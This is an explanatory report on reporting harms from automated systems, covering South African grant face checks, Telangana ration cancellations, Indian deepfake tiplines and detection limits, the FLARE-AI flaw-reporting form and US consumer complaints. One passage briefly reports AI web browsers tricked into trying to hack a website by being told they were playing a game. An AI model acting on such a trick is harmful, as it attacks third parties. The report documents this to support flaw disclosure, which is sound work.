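SASSA suspended 67,868 grants in one quarter, according to the database entry, which cites parliamentary reporting. Failed face recognition was one of several reasons the agency could not verify people, but the entry gives no number for it. Face matching could account for almost none of the suspensions or a large part of them, so quoting 67,868 as the number of people harmed by the software would be wrong.

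The entry also doesn't identify the quarter. If it ended on 31 March 2026, the eLife portal had been open for only two days of it, and nearly all the suspensions must have had other causes. A statement from the Parliament of South Africa gives a similar total, about 70,000 grants that SASSA suspended because people had not come forward for review. Nobody has confirmed that the two figures describe the same grants. Even if they do, "not coming forward" could describe someone who had died, someone who never got the message, or someone who had tried the selfie 22 times.

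The figures for the later review stage are just as hard to interpret. Weekend Argus reported that SASSA had completed 243,275 of 420,000 reviews and that about 169,049 grants had lapsed. If the lapsed grants all came from completed reviews, SASSA ended 69% of the grants it finished checking. But a grant can also lapse because the recipient didn't respond, and 169,049 is close to the 176,725 reviews still incomplete, so most of the lapsed grants may have belonged to people nobody had assessed.

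The government has nevertheless treated falling payments as success. *Biometrics, verification curb social grant fraud* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that the Treasury credits checks on grants with savings of R13.1 billion and plans similar checks for student bursaries and housing subsidies. Payments that SASSA wrongly withholds also count as savings, at least until the agency pays them back. SASSA told Metelerkamp that it carried out 105,600 reviews in the first quarter of the 2026/27 financial year and identified 169 cases of suspected fraud that year. That is about one for every 600 reviews, so most of the savings probably came from people whose circumstances had changed or who hadn't proved that their circumstances were the same.

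SASSA could count the people who fail the face check and then pass the fingerprint check. This would give a minimum for how many genuine recipients the face check rejects, because it would miss anyone who gave up before reaching an office. Damons reports that the agency already has to send the Treasury quarterly figures on grants reviewed, suspended and cancelled, and on money saved. The Treasury could ask it to add the number of grants reinstated, by reason for suspension.

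### Who could have repaired it

Complaints reached SASSA, which apologised for the portal and answered reporters' questions about it. It also knew about the problems at Home Affairs, which it had blamed as early as 2024. There is no public evidence that any complaint reached the company whose software compares the faces.

The AI Incident Database lists the developers only as unnamed makers of facial recognition and identity systems. SASSA told Metelerkamp that it works with "ICT partners and service providers" but did not name them. Ourpower's *SASSA Biometric Verification Now Mandatory for All SRD Applicants* (2026), an unofficial guide to the grants, names the South African company iiDentifii as running the check on the R370 grant, but this doesn't establish who supplies the eLife portal. A pensioner who wanted to tell the developer about a mismatch wouldn't know where to write. Only SASSA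 could pass the message on, and it would need to know that the face comparison had failed, not the PIN or the connection. SASSA would have that information if the contract required the supplier to log the reason for each failure.

Counter staff could correct individual errors by comparing the applicant with the photograph in her identity book. But in June 2026 SASSA threatened to dismiss officials who bypass the biometric system (Mashilo, 2026, *Sassa vows to dismiss officials who bypass biometric grant system*). The threat was aimed at corrupt officials who approve false applications, a real problem, though it may also deter honest clerks from overruling the system.

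### A court-ordered check in Telangana

Officials in the Indian state of Telangana had to go back and check automated cancellations of ration cards. The state used software called Samagra Vedika, which linked records from many government databases to find households too well off for subsidised food. An Al Jazeera investigation in January 2024 reported that the state had cancelled about 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. One belonged to the family of a rickshaw puller, whom the software had confused with a car owner with a similar name.

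In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. About 492,000 people applied for a new check. By July officials had finished about 206,000 of these checks and found about 15,500 of the applicants eligible.

| Quantity | Number | Share of cancelled cards |
|---|---|---|
| Cards cancelled | 1,860,000 | 100% |
| Applications for a new check | 492,000 | 26% |
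| Checks completed | 206,000 | 11% |
| Applicants found eligible | 15,500 | 0.8% |

Al Jazeera treated 7.5% (15,500 of 206,000) as the minimum share of cards that the state had wrongly cancelled. But that figure covers only people who applied and whose cases officials had finished. The share among all cancelled cards could be lower, because people who knew they were eligible had more reason to apply than people who had moved away or had two cards. It could also be higher, if the poorest families never heard about the new check or if officials were reluctant to overturn their own government's decisions. The certain minimum for all cancelled cards is 0.8%.

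The applications are the closest thing to a count of complaints. If 7.5% of the remaining applicants were also eligible, about 37,000 of the 492,000 applications, or one in 13, would involve a wrong cancellation. Counting every application as an error would have greatly exaggerated the harm, but dismissing them all because most applicants were ineligible would have left those 37,000 families without their food ration. Complaints in South Africa are also good leads but a poor measure of harm. Visiting a random sample of people whose grants have lapsed would show much more than counting the messages sent to MPs.

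### What community organisations add

Some of the people worst affected can't use an online complaint form. Metelerkamp met Jakkie Botha, a 63-year-old grandmother in Eldorado Park who has no phone. Botha learned that SASSA had stopped her R2,400 pension only when she went to the bank to ask about it. Elizabeth Raiters, a local activist, goes with people like Botha to the office before dawn. A helper who goes along can write down what happened, including the error message and the clerk's reason, while the details are fresh.

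Helpers also see more than one case. A pensioner whose selfie fails can't tell whether the problem is her photo or the system, but an adviser who sees 20 people fail within an hour can guess that the connection is down. If the 20 people fail on different days and all carry green identity books, the photos are more likely to be the cause. No single recipient could have told Metelerkamp, as Thandi Henkeman of Black Sash did, that many recipients hadn't known they were under review, let alone why. Paralegals, who give basic legal help without being lawyers, can also get a written reason for the decision and help with an appeal.

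#PayTheGrants and the Institute for Economic Justice, a research group, also challenged the rules for the R370 grant in court, with lawyers from the Socio-Economic Rights Institute. In 2025 a high court found that parts of the system, including its review process, had unlawfully excluded millions of eligible people. The state's appeal was due before the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026. The case covered far more than face matching, but it is the only response to these complaints so far that could force SASSA to change its rules.

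These organisations also have coverage gaps. Eldorado Park appears often in the reporting, probably because Raiters works there and reporters know to call her. GroundUp reported that the number of recipients had fallen most in the Eastern Cape (by 76,000) and KwaZulu-Natal (by 74,000), but Metelerkamp's interviews include nobody from either province. The falls may be partly legitimate, as SASSA says, but these provinces would be sensible places to pay for more community monitors. A monitor who visits the same office every week, whether or not anyone has complained, would also record the weeks without problems.

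### The risk of complaining

Metelerkamp interviewed a mother outside the Bellville office in Cape Town who had spent about R350 on three failed trips and asked to remain anonymous. Her daughter, who has epilepsy, was missing school to wait with her. Daily Maverick's 2024 article also quoted a recipient who did not want to be named. There is no documented case here of SASSA punishing someone for complaining, but people have reason to be careful because a family may receive several grants from the same agency, and a complaint about one draws attention to the others.

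Sharolese Zovetski, a mother of seven, lost her child support grants because SASSA thought she had a job. She pointed out to Metelerkamp that the agency was still paying her the R370 grant, which it should have stopped if she had a job. Her argument is strong, but SASSA could make its records consistent by stopping the R370 too. SAnews' *SASSA steps up grant controls* (2026) reported a statement in which the agency defended its reviews and stressed that a grant "is not an unconditional entitlement". Someone who already fears a review could easily take that as a warning.

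An advice office can lower the risk by sending SASSA a batch of cases without names, giving only the date, office, type of identity document and error message for each. An engineer can use these details to look for the fault, but the agency needs to know who a person is to restore their grant. SASSA could make it safer for people to identify themselves by promising in writing that a complaint won't trigger a review of the household's other grants, and by continuing to pay while it investigates.

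## WhatsApp tiplines for suspected deepfakes

In India, anyone who doubts a video or voice recording can forward it to a WhatsApp tipline and ask whether it is a deepfake, a clip in which AI makes someone appear to say or do something they didn't. Sending a report takes a few seconds in an app people already use, whereas people who failed South Africa's face check often had to find out for themselves where to complain. Checking the clips is harder because they often arrive blurred, noisy or re-recorded, and AI-detection software works best on clean ones.

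*WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) dates the first official WhatsApp fact-checking tipline to India's 2019 general election, when PROTO, a media-training startup, ran one with software from the non-profit Meedan. A tipline can reply immediately if a fact-checker has already dealt with the claim, but someone has to analyse a new clip. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, points out that tiplines don't scale beyond existing fact-checks.

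### India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit

The Misinformation Combat Alliance, a group of Indian fact-checkers, media outlets and technology organisations, set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) with support from Meta, which owns WhatsApp. The unit's tipline opened on 25 March 2024, less than a month before voting began in a general election. The alliance now calls itself the Trusted Information Alliance and still runs the unit. Pamposh Raina, who heads it, described the process in *Year of elections* (2024):

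1. A member of the public forwards a voice note or video to the DAU's number. A bot guides them and offers short videos on how to spot a fake.
2. Staff review the file. If they suspect AI, they run it through several detection tools, some from partners and some free.
3. If at least three tools indicate AI, staff send the file to outside experts in forensics and detection. Seven organisations supplied this help in the tipline's early months, according to *MCA’s WhatsApp tipline trusted to combat AI-generated misinformation*.
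4. The DAU writes a report, sends it to the person who forwarded the clip and publishes it on its website. It also posts verdicts on a WhatsApp channel that anyone can follow.

Raina doesn't explain what the sender receives when only one or two tools flag a clip.

Besides sorting clips into real and fake, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) uses the category "cheapfake" in its reports for clips that somebody has slowed down, recut or put in a false context, mostly with ordinary editing software. During the 2024 election, the unit saw fewer full deepfakes than real videos with a synthetic soundtrack. The DAU assesses whether AI was used to make a clip, but it leaves the question of whether the clip's message is true to its partner fact-checkers and adds their findings to its replies. It had 11 partners at launch, according to the World Economic Forum's *Curbing misinformation in India* (2024),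 and 12 by August 2024.

The tipline started in English, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. In December 2024 it added Urdu, Marathi and Bengali, according to Tattle, the Indian technology group that built its software.

The DAU has published little about its workload. By August 2024 it had received "hundreds" of unique audio and video files, mostly videos. Even 999 files would be at most about eight a day, in a country with hundreds of millions of WhatsApp users. Raina did not give a typical turnaround time or the share of files that contained AI, saying only that the unit had found it "in varying degrees". The closest figure comes from BOOM, one of the partner fact-checkers. Chowdhury (2026), in *BOOM Annual Report 2025*, counted 1,067 fact-checks that year, and the share involving AI had doubled to 20%, or roughly 210. But BOOM's journalists choose what to check, so the share among clips that the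 public forwards could be well above or below 20%.

Tattle's *What is the DAU* (2026) describes combining the unit's records into a single dataset for public release. If the dataset includes the dates when files arrived and reports went out, anyone could calculate the turnaround time.

### A court video in Georgia

For clips that are too difficult for a local newsroom, the human rights group WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with specialists in media forensics and AI. According to *Expression of interest*, WITNESS's form for people who want to join, the Force takes some of the most difficult cases, and its growth depends on funding and its partners' capacity. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) reports that about 40 experts analysed dozens of clips in a 2023 pilot and investigated six in depth.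 The Force covers many more countries than the DAU, but a member of the public must first persuade a journalist or an activist to take up the clip.

One of the Force's 2025 cases came from Georgia, where a video had served as evidence in legal proceedings against protesters. According to *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025), a detection tool flagged signs of AI manipulation in the video. If the analysis had stopped there, the protesters' lawyers would have had grounds to call the evidence fabricated. The Force's experts found that the tool's warning came from blurred sections and a red circle around a key area. Somebody had made these ordinary edits to direct attention to the parts of the picture that mattered to the case.

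The experts' finding didn't establish who was in the video or whether the protesters had done what the authorities alleged.

### Why detectors do worse in the field

WITNESS (2025) reports that detection tools are highly accurate when one person speaks directly to the camera with clear sound and no background noise, but that most manipulated clips online are very different from this.

Copying is a large part of the problem. Platforms compress videos on upload, which removes fine detail that detectors rely on. The Force's tools gave no conclusive result on a suspected fake of the Russian politician Vladimir Medinsky making an obscene gesture during peace talks because the resolution was too low. People also record media as it plays on another device. One clip of an Israeli strike on Tehran in June 2025 was a recording of security-camera footage playing on a monitor. The Force received an alleged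 WhatsApp conversation of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales as a recording of the audio playing on another device. A tipline's bot could reduce this problem by asking senders for the earliest copy they can find, though in a WhatsApp group even that copy may have been copied many times.

Audio is harder to check than images, especially when music or background noise covers the speech. In cases involving Khmer, Bolivian Spanish and Libyan Arabic dialects, the experts said that the tools were less accurate because their training data lacked these languages. A human listener could normally catch the tool's mistakes, but some of the experts didn't know the language either and had to accept the tool's result. Shaikh (2025) also reports in *Inside India's Attempt to Tame Deepfakes* that detection tools are inconsistent across languages.

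A listener who knows the language can also catch what a tool misses. *How AI-Driven Deepfakes Are Fueling Disinformation Against India On X* (Rebelo, Alphonso and Chowdhury, 2025) reports that Raina identified Urdu words in cloned voices of India's military leaders and noticed distorted name tags and insignia on their uniforms.

Detectors could struggle with faces that are rare in their training data, as they do with rare languages. The Force's 2025 cases revealed a more basic gap, which is that many detectors analyse only faces. They are of little use on footage of explosions, fires or night-time operations, which makes up much of what people send from a war.

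Detection tools vary widely in measured performance. *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested popular commercial detectors on real political deepfakes. For still images, four tools scored above 90% on AUC, the chance that a tool rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine image. Only two had an accuracy above 90%, possibly because a tool can rank images well but set its cut-off between real and fake in the wrong place for this kind of material. The tool Deepfake Detector had an AUC of 68.6%, where guessing would give 50%, and classified 49.6% of the images correctly.

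The DAU asks the public for audio and video, so these image results are only a rough guide to its work. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that the German broadcaster DW tested three audio detectors: Hiya, DeepfakeTotal and DeepFake-O-Meter. DW's team couldn't fully recommend any of them, because each voice generator requires a detector trained on its output. Audio from a newly released generator may therefore go undetected for a while.

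The DAU's rule of three tools is a sensible response, but its value depends on the clip. Suppose staff run five tools that make mistakes independently:

| Clip | Chance that each tool flags it | Chance that at least three of five do |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 10% | 0.9% |
| Clean fake | 90% | 99.1% |
| Noisy fake | 40% | 31.7% |

The rule nearly eliminates false alarms and catches almost every clean fake, but it misses two-thirds of the noisy ones, more than a single tool would. In practice, the tools' mistakes also aren't independent. A red circle or heavy compression may mislead all five, and three tools that make the same mistake are no better than one. Staff can still send a doubtful clip to an expert, and they should do so more readily when the sound is poor or the tools handle the language badly.

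### Real recordings that people call fake

Tiplines also receive genuine clips. Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic material as AI-generated is growing even faster than AI manipulation itself. A politician can dismiss an embarrassing recording by calling it a deepfake, and the Force has found it far harder to prove a recording is real than to prove it is fake.

Suppose a noisy recording has an even chance of being fake, and a tool finds no AI. At the rates in the table, the tool would miss 60% of noisy fakes and correctly pass 90% of genuine clips, so the chance that the recording is fake falls only from 50% to 40% (0.6 ÷ 1.5). "No AI detected" is therefore weak evidence that a noisy clip is genuine, and a tipline that reported it as "real" would mislead the sender.

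Stronger evidence takes more work. In the Morales investigation, a native Spanish linguist studied a recording's rhythm and grammar and helped confirm that it was authentic. One team checked a recording supposedly of Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure by making its own AI clone of his voice and comparing it with the submitted audio. Experts can also compare a recording with genuine samples of the speaker to help rule out a human impersonator. Claure's many interviews provide such samples, but a district official or village headteacher may have no public recordings.

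### Clips that nobody forwards

People send a tipline only clips they already suspect, so it may receive many reports of a crude fake and none of a convincing one. A fall in reports could therefore mean that there are fewer fakes or that they have become more convincing.

The study of Sudan describes WhatsApp groups as incubators of disinformation and AI propaganda. WhatsApp encrypts messages, so neither the company nor outside researchers can monitor what circulates in the groups. The best argument for tiplines is that members who forward clips are one of the few sources of information about these groups. But a clip arrives with no record of how many groups it has reached. The DAU could publish the number of different people who sent in each clip to give a rough idea of which clips were spreading, though this would still favour clips from groups whose members know about the tipline.

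Public platforms use the crowd differently. On X, users write Community Notes to correct misleading posts, and a note appears only when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. The Trusted Information Alliance's *Community Notes as One Layer in a Multi-Stack Moderation System* (2025) counted 2,241 notes in Indian languages, fewer than one in a thousand of all notes, and raters had judged only 55 of them helpful. One Marathi post with an AI-altered video had notes, but none got enough support to appear. The alliance has an interest in arguing for professional fact-checkers, but the counts support its case. A tipline can act on one worried person's report, while a note needs a large pool of raters who read the same language.

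However, both systems leave some languages with little or no coverage. X had 10 notes in Gujarati, 13 in Kannada and 2 in Punjabi, and the tipline's seven languages include none of these.

The tipline also doesn't suit some of the people whom deepfakes hurt most. Raina named politicians, business leaders, actors and news anchors as the main targets, but strangers would also recognise and wonder about these people. India's IT ministry told the Delhi High Court in March 2025 that deepfakes targeting women had risen during state elections, according to ThePrint's *AI-driven scams & deepfakes targeting women on the rise*. A woman with a fake nude image of herself is unlikely to send it to a unit that publishes its findings.

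Confidential services are a better fit for such cases. IWF's *Meri Trustline* describes an Indian helpline that young people can contact on WhatsApp about sexual images online. A counsellor can give the child a secure, single-use link for sending the images to analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. In 2025 the foundation received 184 reports this way and judged 86 of them criminal. The reports aren't limited to AI images, but a similar service could accept deepfakes of adults.

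### Who receives the verdict

The DAU makes most of its verdicts public, sending them to the person who submitted the clip, its website, its WhatsApp channel and its partner newsrooms. The sender can post the report back to the group where the clip appeared, but others there may not see it. The Force sends its findings to the journalists and fact-checkers who requested them. Those journalists increasingly ask for detailed explanations as well as a verdict, because their readers doubt a label alone. They asked for a full analysis of a deepfake of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, even though the video was clearly manipulated.

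The DAU has passed cases to ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic voices, and Raina reports that the company banned a series of users as a result. This is one of the few examples in which a report from an ordinary phone user could lead to action by a developer. ElevenLabs could ban these users because they had accounts with it, but a ban can't stop someone who clones a voice with free software on their own computer.

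It is less clear how tipline reports reach the platforms. Rebelo and colleagues found that X had suspended some accounts behind the military deepfakes, or withheld them in India, after people reported them. They also found that the Indian government had pressed X to withhold accounts. Officials have a faster route than fact-checkers. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) reports that platforms now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after a notice. A report from the Deepfakes Analysis Unit (DAU) is not an official notice, so it doesn't trigger that deadline.

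Meta could make the unit's reports more effective on its own services. Hindustan Times' *I4C flags fake govt scheme ads on Meta, calls from Pakistan numbers* (October 2026) reported that India's cybercrime centre had warned of fraudulent Facebook and Instagram adverts that use deepfakes of political leaders. Meta supports the tipline and also sells the advertising space. It could agree to review, within a fixed time, any advert that the DAU identifies as a deepfake, and to publish how many it removes. Adverts would be a good place to start, since Meta can see who paid for them and how many people they reached, which it can't do for a video in a private group.

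## FLARE-AI and the route from a report to developers

The Deepfakes Analysis Unit could alert ElevenLabs to cloned voices because its staff knew which company to contact, but most people who find a fault in an AI system don't know where to report it. In July 2026 a group of researchers released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free web form that turns one account of a problem into a report for every organisation that should see it. Its design addresses most of the obstacles that keep reports from reaching developers, but there is no evidence yet that it has led to a fix.

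### Why reports go astray

Before designing the form, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 well-known reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers, and the rest to security organisations and public trackers. These seven show how much they differ:

| Form | What it takes | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
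| Google | Security vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI, security | Security vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI, content | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Security vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents, mainly attacks on AI | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards, vulnerabilities | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Three of the 12 accept anonymous reports, eight have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, and nine offer a way to make a problem public. The OECD's form was not yet open to the public. The other 11 forms have at least 100 required fields in total.

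Five of the 12 accept only security problems. A security vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, and companies often repair one quickly. Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, describes how the company LayerX found it could trick AI web browsers into trying to hack a website by persuading the model that it was playing a game. LayerX says the browsers' makers have fixed the problem. When a model gives an honest user wrong advice, there is no attacker, and there may be no single line of code to repair. Transluce, an AI testing group, tells developers about problems under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which puts most of the faults the group finds in model behaviour into a separate category, "behavioral flaws".

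Longpre and colleagues found that many of the AI researchers they consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or didn't know which one to use for a particular flaw. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of reports. As a result, people post many jailbreaks (tricks that make a model ignore its rules) on social media instead.

A report to one developer may not reach others whose systems have the same flaw. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), an earlier proposal from the same circle of researchers, pointed out that a flaw in one system is often present in similar ones. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre wrote in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that telling a dozen organisations could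 take a researcher a day or more.

Reports also tend to lack the details that developers need to find a fault. Claude, for example, comes in several families and versions, with optional modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website or other companies' products. A developer needs to know the model's name and version, how the person accessed it, and sometimes the country, because laws differ. Most of the forms have a field for the model's name and leave the rest to free text.

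### One report from a farm near Kano

An invented case shows how FLARE-AI works. A farmer near Kano, in northern Nigeria, uses a local company's phone app. The app sends her questions to a commercial model made by a large American developer, but nothing on the screen shows this. She asks in Hausa how much insecticide to mix for her cowpeas, and the app answers 400 ml for a 16-litre sprayer. The English label on the bottle gives 40 ml. The spray scorches her crop and makes her ill for two days.

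FLARE-AI has eight steps. For her, the main work would be this:

1. **Classification.** The form asks three yes/no questions: whether the problem involves child sexual abuse material, whether it has already caused harm, and whether someone with bad intent could use it. She answers no, yes and no.
2. **The system and the reporter.** She names the app and chooses "unknown" for the model. Contact details are optional.
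3. **The harm.** She picks physical and economic harm from a list, and narrower choices open under each. She rates how bad the problem is for one person and, separately, for society.
4. **The account.** She describes what happened and when. If she can, she adds the exact exchange, a screenshot and the steps that would reproduce the answer.
5. **The file.** The form produces a report that she can download.
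6. **The recipients.** The form suggests organisations based on her answers, and she decides which of them should get the report.

The form requires only six items: the reporter's identifier, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kind of harm and the time. It has up to 30 fields in full, but it shows a question only when earlier answers make it relevant, so the farmer would never see the questions about an attacker's methods.

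The second and third answers in step 1 sort reports into four types:

| | Harm has happened | No harm yet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could misuse it | Security incident | Vulnerability |
| No likely misuse | Real-world incident | Hazard |

Her case is a real-world incident. If she had noticed the error before spraying, it would have been a hazard. FLARE-AI would still have accepted her report, but a form limited to incidents might not have.

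If a person answers yes to the question about child abuse material, the form stops the submission and directs them to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such images can be a crime even when they are evidence. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gave any guidance on this. Child-safety experts warned that people might file such a case under "harms to children" or human rights, so the designers made the warning appear for those categories too.

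The downloaded file is in JSON-LD, a text format that gives every entry a machine-readable label. The labels point to shared definitions, so "affected system" has the same meaning for a developer as in an incident database. Software can convert the file into formats that some recipients already use. Shared categories would also provide the common headings needed to calculate the proportional reporting ratio.

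The separate ratings for individuals and society came from academic researchers, who noted that subtle misinformation may look minor to one person but be severe at scale. For example, one scorched field is a small loss for a country, but an app that gave the same dose to 50,000 farmers could poison many of them.

### How it was built, and what it does so far

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, nine of them from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People who receive reports wanted more detail and people who write them wanted fewer questions, so the team compromised on the conditional form. Security researchers also used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They had trouble with unclear terms, missing "unknown" options and a file upload with no space to explain the file, all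 of which the team fixed.

Those tests showed that specialists could describe a flaw they already understood, but they did not cover users who get a bad answer and only suspect a flaw. The 14 academics all came from American universities, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly consulted organisations in North America and Europe. They have not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs. In their comparison, FLARE-AI collected more kinds of information than any of the 12 alternatives, but they chose the categories themselves, and the OECD's proposed form covered only one fewer.

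The paper describes a system that can send a report to dozens of organisations, but at the launch on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called the public version a demo and said it sent reports directly to only a few organisations that had agreed beforehand. For the others, choosing recipients produced a list and a file, so the reporter would have to pass the report on.

One recipient connected to FLARE-AI is VINCE, the platform the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University uses to handle software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, staff are supposed to review the report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure with the developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. They can also assign the flaw a number in the international catalogue of vulnerabilities and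 publish a note about it. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the centre's AI incident team, explained that someone who spots a problem in one system isn't checking whether other vendors share the weakness, which her staff can do.

This is a strong route for reporting a flaw that an attacker could use. It is less clear that the centre would take up a report of wrong advice on cowpeas. Neither the university nor Zhu and colleagues said how many reports had been filed or gave an example of a flaw that a developer had fixed because of one, so the best evidence for FLARE-AI is still its design.

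### The farmer's difficulties

The farmer would have trouble submitting her report, before anyone had to decide whether it was urgent. The demo is in English, its designers describe no Hausa version, and she would need a browser and a working connection to use it. By contrast, the Med Safety app that Ugandan health workers used could store a report until the phone was back online, and a WhatsApp tipline needs only a forwarded message.

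She also loses the form's main advantage by choosing "unknown" for the model. FLARE-AI adds the developer to the list of recipients when the reporter names one of its models. Without that name, the report may go to a database or a security centre but not to the company that trained the model. The local app company may not be on the list either. Longpre and colleagues warn that small developers will find it harder to use machine-readable reports, and they leave to future work the faults that pass from a model into products connected to it, such as the one she is reporting.

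The wrong dose may have arisen because the model handles Hausa badly, because the app translated the farmer's question into English and lost a decimal point when translating the answer back, or because the company loaded a faulty table of doses. The farmer can't tell which of these happened, but a few tests could help identify the cause. If the app gives the right dose in English, the problem is probably in how it handles Hausa. If the developer's own chatbot also gives 400 ml in Hausa, the model is the most likely cause, although the chatbot and the app may run on different settings. If models from other developers make the same mistake, all of those developers should get the report.

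Because a chatbot's answers vary, reproducing the wrong dose could take dozens of attempts. An office with a good connection could do this in an afternoon, but it is too much to ask of someone who pays for data by the megabyte.

A local intermediary, such as a farmers' cooperative or an advice office like those that help grant recipients in South Africa, would therefore have to do most of the work of turning a farmer's account into a completed form.

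| What a developer needs | What the farmer has | What the intermediary would add |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The app's name | A call to the app company, plus the date and the app's version |
| The exact exchange | Perhaps a screenshot | The original Hausa, with a translation beside it |
| Proof that the advice was wrong | A label she may not be able to read | The label, checked by an agronomist |
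| A fault that can be reproduced | One answer | Repeated tests, in Hausa and English, on several models |
| Somebody to ask for more | A phone, possibly shared | A permanent address and a person who will answer |

The report should keep the original Hausa alongside the translation, because the error may lie in a single word. A Hausa speaker who knows farming would have an advantage here, as the Kreyòl speakers did in Haiti.

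The intermediary would also have to keep its own records. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so if a second farmer reported the same dose a month later, nothing in the form would connect the two. Dai and colleagues see the same gap in flaw disclosure generally. A log of app, language, crop and dose would be enough to start with. Because the code is open, a Nigerian group could translate the form, add crops and pesticides to its lists, and accept reports by voice note.

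The cooperative's most useful step wouldn't involve a developer at all. It could warn its members about the dose the same day.

### Complaints that companies must answer

FLARE-AI does not oblige companies to reply to reports, whereas banks, lenders and debt collectors must answer the complaints that the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) forwards to them. The CFPB received about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It referred 3% to other regulators, found 7% not actionable and sent 5,984,100 to more than 4,000 companies. The companies answered more than 99% of those on time, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB received 6.6M consumer complaints in 2025* (2026).

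Companies often answer a complaint with only an explanation. In 2024 the bureau sent companies 159,700 complaints about debt collection. Mondaq's *CFPB releases annual report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA)* reported that companies closed 67% with an explanation, 27% with help other than money and 0.2% with money. About 43,000 people therefore got other help, and about 320 were paid. Some of the remaining complaints must have been mistaken, but the figures don't show how many. The bureau checks only that the person has dealt with the company, not whether the allegation is accurate, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB private education loan ombudsman receives record number of complaints* (2026).

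That check would cause problems if a regulator copied it for AI. The farmer has dealt with the app company but not with the model's developer, so her complaint would not reach the developer. A patient whose doctor uses an AI scribe has dealt with neither the scribe's maker nor the company behind its model. An AI version would need to accept complaints from people who are not customers and require the deployer to pass them up the supply chain.

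AI complaints would be easier to settle in one respect, because anyone can ask the app about cowpeas again, whereas outsiders can rarely tell whether a debt collector's explanation is true. A company that closed the complaint as "fixed" could give the date and the new version, and the cooperative could test the claim in a few minutes.

The bureau's experience also supports a warning from Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence. She told Knight that reporting schemes can face a flood of issues, many of them not serious, and need credible organisations behind them. The CFPB received 1.6 million complaints in 2023, 3.2 million in 2024 and 6.6 million in 2025. It blamed abuse by credit-repair firms and social media influencers and announced changes to its portal (Berry, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, 2026). The bureau described the system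 as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", and its latest staffing plan would leave the response team 40% smaller than at the start of 2025 (WTOP, *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB*, 2026). Former employees and consumer advocates suspect that the agency wants fewer complaints, and nobody outside the bureau can easily tell how much of the increase was fake.

FLARE-AI could multiply duplicate reports. If 1,000 people reported the same viral mistake and each sent it to 12 organisations, those organisations would have 12,000 reports to sort between them. Security researchers suggested that the form detect reports with similar meanings even when the wording differs, though this isn't among the main changes that Longpre and colleagues list. Any such filter should merge the copies but keep the count, because 1,000 independent reports provide evidence that a single report doesn't.

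In August 2026 the CFPB decided to stop publishing people's own descriptions of what had happened to them. *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives* (Berry, 2026) reports that the bureau's reason was that the descriptions are one-sided, which is true of any field report. *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that they had informed several investigations at the news organisation ProPublica. Scott Pluta, who once directed the bureau's complaints office and now works on AI deployment, argued against the decision in *I Led the Team That Built the CFPB's Complaint Database* (2026). Losing such descriptions would be worse for AI reports, because a reader learns very little from "Wrong information, farming app", while the text of the answer contains the dose. A public AI register could publish the exchange without the person's name, provided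 it asked for consent first, which the mappers in Haiti did not do properly.

### Whether replies keep people reporting

There is little evidence for the seemingly obvious idea that people who get an answer are more likely to report again. Complaints to the CFPB doubled year after year while nearly all of them received timely answers. That fits the idea, but the influencers and credit-repair firms would also explain the growth, and an unsatisfying answer can lead to another complaint.

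Health workers in Uganda named the lack of replies as one reason they didn't report drug reactions. The Med Safety trial can't show whether the alerts they got through the app helped, because it tested the app as a whole. South Africa's grant recipients, who depended on the money, kept complaining through long periods of silence, to activists, journalists and members of parliament as well as to the agency. A farmer who has lost one crop, by contrast, can delete the app and stop reporting.

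Longpre and colleagues have designed a way for recipients to send status updates back to reporters, but it will work only if reporters leave contact details and developers update the status. A useful reply to the farmer would be a phone call in Hausa, within a day or two, giving her the correct dose. The cooperative could make that call long before a developer had changed anything. A later call could tell her whether the company had fixed the app or refused to.

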